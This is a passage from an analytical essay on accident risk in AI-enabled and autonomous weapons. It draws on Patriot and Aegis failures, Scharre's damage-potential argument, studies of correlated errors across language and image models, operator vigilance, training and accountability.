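The Pentagon has also been trying to get new weapons to units sooner. In October 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up defences against drones, and a spokesperson said that the task force in charge "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that guidance in November aimed to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons. The department has a strong argument for speed, since drones change quickly and troops can die while they wait for an approved defence. But the crews of counter-drone weapons will face Patriot's old problem of telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, often with little time.

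The White House memorandum applies similar reasoning to AI in general. It blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption, and states that rivals deploy autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for the use of AI and gives no role to an outside regulator.

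Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks of changing the weapons directive. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops, and warned that an accident with a "hastily fielded" system could lead allies to restrict American access to their bases. In February the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That inference is too strong, because a government can refuse to let a supplier set its rules and still keep strict rules of its own. But the rejection does leave more depending on the Pentagon's rules, including the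 weapons directive, whose next version the public has not seen.

Ding's theory is compatible with fast procurement by the Pentagon. Kessel Run worked partly because it was fast. Early fielding can reduce accidents if users report problems to people who can still change the design, and if somebody checks each change. Buying a finished product quickly can skip both steps. The memorandum encourages agencies to adapt commercial AI, but Ding warns that feeding users' experience back into commercial software may cost too much. Some commercial firms, however, have more practice with short development cycles than traditional defence contractors.

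AI may also make known faults easier to fix. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the procedures took effect on 8 September 2026. If programmers can rewrite a display in days, the Army has less excuse for fielding a bad one. But each new version still needs testing, and its operators may have to unlearn habits that were correct a week earlier.

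The largest reorganisation is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), the command is meant to address a procurement system that cannot keep pace with technology. A memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. The memo's mission statement stresses rapid production and low cost but does not mention testing or operator skill, though it is only one sentence long.

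The same memo set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for instructing the services on career fields for robotics. This could matter more to operators than the new headquarters, because a separate career field could keep them in the job for the several years that Hawley thought Patriot crews needed, if the services let them stay at the controls instead of promoting them into staff posts.

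## Which lessons apply to AI-enabled and autonomous weapons

Engineers wrote the rules for Patriot and Aegis by hand. Newer military software learns from data, and some weapons can attack with no operator watching, so some lessons from the older systems may not apply. With a decision-support system such as Maven, a person still approves each target and can approve a wrong one. The experiments on advice and vigilance apply fairly directly to that person. No one approves targets for an unsupervised autonomous weapon once it starts searching. People control it earlier, when they design and test it and decide where, for how long and against what to release it.

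*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers are wrong to treat AI as so new that they must reinvent safety for it. AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two categories. It measures one component, but accidents also depend on the organisation around that component. Boeing, for example, cited a subsystem's good record on a military tanker when it added the subsystem to the 737 MAX airliner. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. A model that recognises tanks well in one country could fail in a similar way in another. The argument is strong for lessons about how organisations behave, but weaker for lessons that depend on an operator understanding the machine, because learned software is harder to understand.

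### Damage before anyone can stop it

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) compared autonomous weapons with similar weapons that need a person's approval for each target. Even if both use the same sensor and software, and so make the same mistakes, the autonomous weapon is riskier because it can do more harm before somebody corrects it. Scharre calls this possible harm the weapon's damage potential, which depends on how destructive each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to notice a fault and intervene.

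Two existing anti-radar weapons illustrate the difference. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has already chosen. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and dive into any enemy radar it finds. If both misidentified a certain civilian radar as military, the HARM would hit it only if the radar came into the missile's narrow field of view during those few minutes, whereas the Harpy would have hours to find it over a wide area. Each can destroy only one target, but a reusable autonomous drone with the same seeker could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

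Identical weapons also share their faults, so they can all fail at once, whereas a group of pilots is very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, because testing had missed a software flaw.

Suppose each drone carries four missiles, and a fault makes it attack a wrong target every ten minutes. The number of wrong attacks is the number of drones, times each drone's rate of attack, times the delay before someone stops them, up to the total number of missiles they carry.

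| Drones with the fault | Time until someone stops them | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 hours | 4 (all its missiles) |
| 100 | 2 minutes | About 20 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 100 |
| 100 | 2.5 hours | 400 (all their missiles) |

A commander could cut the 100 wrong attacks to 20 by stopping the drones within two minutes or by releasing only 20 of them. Releasing fewer drones works even if the enemy jams the radio link.

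Shared faults matter even when machines are safer on average. Suppose each of 100 human operators attacks a wrong target on one day in 100, or about one wrong attack a day in total. Suppose also that 100 identical drones share a fault that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes each of them attack one wrong target. The drones average one wrong attack every ten days, a tenth of the operators' rate, but their wrong attacks come 100 at a time. If the operators err independently, the chance of ten or more wrong attacks on a given day is below one in a million. The drones would probably kill fewer people by mistake over a long war, but the operators would be safer in a tense standoff, where 100 wrong attacks in a day could start a war.

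Scharre somewhat overstates the difference between varied people and identical machines, because armies train people to behave alike. Patriot crews all learned to trust the system and fire early, so their errors were correlated, though less strongly than errors in copies of the same software.

Scharre also thinks that human control of Patriot kept the 2003 shootdowns from multiplying, because people could halt the system once it had gone wrong. That is plausible, although a second shootdown followed ten days later. But people can only halt a system for an error they know about. An air force soon knows when one of its jets is missing, but staff who use a decision-support system may never learn that a man killed in a strike was not a militant. A fault can then go unnoticed for months or years and affect many more targets, even though a person approves each one. Scharre's argument about autonomous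 weapons therefore applies to decision support too.

### Enemies who provoke failures

Unlike a nuclear power station, a weapon is used against an enemy who may hack it, feed it false signals, or learn how it behaves and exploit that. Opposing systems may also interact in ways that neither side planned. Scharre compares such interactions to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs helped to push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Stock exchanges have since used automatic halts to interrupt such falls, but no equivalent authority can pause a war.

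Investigators did not report that an enemy had deliberately deceived the equipment in any of the Patriot and warship accidents. These accidents therefore provide little evidence about how often enemies will do so, and failure rates in peacetime tests will probably be lower than those in war.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2016) points out that a commander does not want a weapon to be too predictable, because the enemy could then counter it. The commander may also prefer radio silence to supervising the weapon. Safety measures that rely on predictable behaviour and constant communication therefore have military disadvantages, and units under fire may give them up.

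### Whether people can still act as the safeguard

The UN study came out of an expert meeting that included Scharre and UNIDIR's John Borrie, who had applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in a 2014 talk, so it is not independent support for Scharre's view. Scharre recommends combining the machine's speed and precision with a person who can step in when it fails. UNIDIR is more pessimistic about the person's role and doubts that such teams would be enough to prevent accidents, because the person has to anticipate what the machine will do. That is hard with a learned system, because even its designers may not fully understand why it produces a given output, and engineers cannot formally prove how it will behave.

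Researchers have since developed better ways to look inside these models. But in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) judge that the methods still cannot provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

The disagreement between Scharre and UNIDIR depends largely on how much time and information people have. The missile-warning officers of 1979 and 1980 had enough of both and were a good safeguard, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either. Adding a person helps much more when there is enough time and information, whether or not the software learns.

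In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) draws on research into high-reliability organisations. He argues that people and AI together must work as such an organisation in any high-risk use, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. He gives the example of face recognition used by police in South Wales, which correctly identified 234 wanted people over 15 deployments but also raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff following careful procedures could check each alarm before acting, but an officer wearing a camera could not do so while facing a possibly armed suspect.

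The same test would allow a targeting cell to use AI if it had hours to check each site and spent them checking. It would rule out many air defences. Hawley judged that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations, so Dietterich's rule would probably have barred them from using automatic mode in Iraq in 2003, when Patriot also stopped at least eight ballistic missiles. The rule makes more sense for attacks that can be delayed than for urgent defence.

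Scharre doubts that armed forces can create enough organisations of this kind. His best example is SUBSAFE, the U.S. Navy's submarine safety programme. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. After the programme began in 1963 it lost only one, which the programme had not certified. But Scharre thinks it would be practically impossible to apply such standards to every autonomous weapon across many services and countries. SUBSAFE also deals largely with design, materials and construction, which change less than crews and software do.

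According to Dietterich, who cites a later book by Scharre, the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* accident. Either the practices had lapsed on the *Gettysburg* by 2024 or they were not enough for a ship that had barely trained with its group.

### A second AI model as a check

Dietterich recommends building systems from several different models, so that an error in one does not decide the outcome. As with any redundant check, how well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models answering written questions. It is still relevant to weapons because defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz think the contractors will probably build those companies' models into military tools.

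*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, so a buyer who chooses the two best models on the market may not get independent answers.

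Voting among models does not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, and together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of that quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time on a test of Colombian law, compared with 90 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to nearly every question, but it was impossible to tell from the vote which one.

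Measures of how similar two models are can also understate how often many models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems. The similarities between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. The difference rests on only 17 problems, so its size is uncertain. Choosing models from different families may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairs from different families had less similar errors than pairs from the same family, but accepted the same false claims nearly as often.

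Image tasks are closer to what a weapon does, and their results are more mixed. In tests reported in *HiBug2* (2025), the kinds of image that four object detectors handled worst overlapped by 86 per cent on average. For three models that only classified images, the overlap was 31 per cent. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) found that a different, cheaper model exposed 61 per cent of the misses by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 on image tasks, while asking GPT-6.1 again exposed 17 per cent. These percentages come from only 23 misses, and the second model also flagged more items for checking. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the finding in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) that when a model failed twice on the same image, the two failures were identical in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

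The lesson about redundancy is stronger for AI, because shared models and training data give redundant systems another way to fail together. An armed force should therefore expect a second copy of a model to add little protection against failure, and a different model to add substantial protection only sometimes.

People may be more varied checkers than models. Kohli puts human annotators at four to six effective votes, compared with about two for the models. But a person also needs separate evidence. In 1999 an American F-15E crew over Serbia were steering a missile towards the coordinates of what their headquarters supposed was a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the missile's camera showed what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left the crew diverted it into a field. They caught the mistake because they could see the target for themselves. If they had been looking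 at the headquarters' list instead, as some users of decision-support systems do, they would have had no reason to stop.

### Vigilance and plausible errors

In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, because an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Odd numbers on their screens had also made the American officers suspicious in 1980. When a decision-support system labels a school as a barracks, the label does not look odd, so the staff using the system have to look for errors that resemble correct answers.

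Confidence scores may not help operators spot errors. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled pictures of static and wavy lines as animals or objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The labels were obviously wrong to anyone who saw the pictures, but an operator given only a label and its score would not have known to reject the label. Staying alert for rare errors is therefore also a problem in decision support, and probably a harder one.

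Software can do some of the monitoring by checking whether a model contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues tested each model on pairs of opposite claims, of which exactly one was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check works without knowing the right answer. A targeting staff could ask a model separately whether a building is in military use and whether it is purely civilian. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. The check missed the remaining errors because the models' answers were consistent. It is easy to run, but passing it does not show that a target is valid.

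An unsupervised autonomous weapon has no operator who could become bored. Boredom is instead a problem for the people who test the weapon, read its records and monitor the fleet. The experiments are only a rough guide for these people because they have more time but see less of each engagement.

### Training for software that changes

Programmers wrote the Patriot system's definition of an anti-radiation missile, so an instructor could explain to a crew why the system might mistake a fast aircraft descending towards them for one. When a learned model mislabels an image, even its engineers may not know which feature caused the error. Crews can still practise on examples of the model's errors, which worked in the small process-plant experiment. But trainers have to find those errors by testing, and crews may not recognise a new error that differs from the examples.

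Updates make this harder because a new version may remove the mistakes that crews have learned to catch and introduce others. The Patriot unit in the 2006 test struggled with one new version of hand-written software after months of preparation, so operators of a model that changes every few weeks could find that they never catch up. This is an inference, since public research on how military crews cope with frequent AI updates seems to be lacking. A sensible precaution would be to treat any update that changes the pattern of errors as new equipment, and to retest the crew as well as the model.

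For autonomous weapons, training matters most for the commander who sets the launch limits. Scharre thinks effective control depends partly on predicting how the weapon will behave in a particular place, including its failures. For example, a commander who does not know that a drone confuses farm vehicles with launchers would not know to limit it to areas without farms.

### Learning from failure and from users

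The ability to learn from failure is worth more with AI than with human crews. When one copy of a model fails, its owner learns something about all the others, and a correction can reach each unit as soon as that unit has a connection. By contrast, changing how thousands of soldiers behave takes years, and the correction for Patriot's clock reached Dhahran a day too late.

However, a bad correction spreads just as fast. Retraining a model to fix one error can also change its behaviour elsewhere, so each repair needs testing on cases that used to work. The organisational obstacles also remain, because using a learned model would not make an office more willing to report its own near misses. Kroll and colleagues argue that before many disasters people already knew of the hazard, but the organisation did not act on it. The outdated record at Minab seems to fit this pattern.

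User feedback matters more for learned systems because developers cannot test them in every situation they will meet. UNIDIR asks how designers could ensure that a weapon allowed to attack any vehicle in an area would recognise an ambulance or a bus full of civilians that arrived later. It also notes that Google's driverless cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads by 2016 and that Google still wanted considerably more testing. Armed forces cannot collect comparable experience of combat before a war.

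Users of decision-support systems can report bad recommendations, if they learn of them. An autonomous weapon may have no user nearby when it attacks, and one like the Harpy destroys itself along with its target. Its developers will learn little about its mistakes unless it transmits what it detected before the attack and somebody examines the site afterwards.

### The case for more automation

Automation also prevents accidents. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, automatically creates a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that the area is clear. Scharre thinks the machine keeps track of aircraft more precisely than people could. On the *Vincennes*, too, the computer had the right altitude when the crew had it wrong.

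People can also die when a crew distrusts a correct warning. The one Scud that Patriot missed at Dhahran killed far more people than Patriot's two shootdowns in 2003, although a software fault caused the miss, not a sceptical crew. A rule that made crews hesitate over every ballistic missile warning might save some aircraft but increase total deaths.

Some attacks leave no time for a person to contribute. According to Scharre, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a supervised automatic mode by 2016. He compares the problem to chess, in which teams of people and computers could then beat computers alone. But when each player had only 30 to 60 seconds, the human partner added nothing and could introduce errors. Under such time pressure, a rule that a person must approve every shot keeps someone at the console but does not provide a useful check.

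Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that an autonomous weapon's reliability depends on the task, the user and the institution in which the weapon operates, so it should not be judged in isolation. Wood would instead compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones, since soldiers with ordinary weapons also kill the wrong people.

Wood is right about the comparison, and it supports the main lesson of the Patriot accidents, that an army has to assess the crew and the weapon together. If reliability depends on the institution, buyers can learn little from good results in one army about how a weapon will perform for an ally that trains its crews less. The comparison also requires error rates for people using conventional weapons, and armed forces rarely have them. Two arrangements with the same average error rate can also carry very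 different risks if errors happen one at a time in one and a hundred at once in the other.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact in a crash. UNIDIR similarly warns that people who design or operate autonomous weapons could become "designated scapegoats" for systems they cannot reasonably understand. An operator with ten seconds to veto a machine's choice is in this position, as is an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day from a database they cannot check.

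The accidents described earlier only partly support the idea. The closest match is the officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the F/A-18 shootdown. But nobody faced discipline over the Tornado or the *Vincennes*, and the Navy mostly blamed its later accidents on the ships' senior officers, who had some power over training and settings. Inquiries in these cases more often stopped at the ship or battery, leaving out designers and higher commanders, than put all the blame on a junior operator. The cases are few, all involve American forces, and AI-enabled systems could produce a different pattern.

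An operator who had time, good evidence and the authority to stop an attack, but did not check the evidence, shares responsibility for the attack. It is hard for inquiries to establish what an operator could have done, but records of what the screen showed, how long the operator had and what would have happened if they had refused would help. An unsupervised weapon has no operator to blame, so responsibility should fall on those who approved its design, tests and launch. If their decisions are not recorded, perhaps no one will be held responsible.

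The confidence ratings below are judgments about how well each lesson transfers, based on how directly the evidence concerns learned software or weapons.

| Lesson | Supporting evidence | Condition for transfer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that share a cause fail together | Missile-warning alarms, Black Hawk shootdown, tests of AI models | The checks share a model, training data or a database | High for copies of one model, moderate for different models |
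| People miss rare errors | Laboratory studies, Patriot | A person still approves or supervises attacks | High for decision support, low for unsupervised weapons |
| Crews need practice with the machine's errors | Process-plant experiment, Patriot tests | Trainers know the errors of the current version | Low to moderate |
| Organisations must act on known faults | Dhahran, *Gettysburg*, reports on Minab | Units report faults, and developers test each repair | High |
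| Users should shape the software | Aegis displays, Kabul airlift | Someone observes the results and can reach the developers | Moderate |
| High-reliability practices reduce accidents | Aircraft carriers, SUBSAFE | Staff have time to question the machine | Moderate for planned strikes, low for fast defence |
| Limits on numbers, area and time contain a fault | Scharre's argument, F-22 computer failure | Many identical weapons, or a long delay before anyone notices | Moderate, because the logic is strong but combat evidence is scarce |
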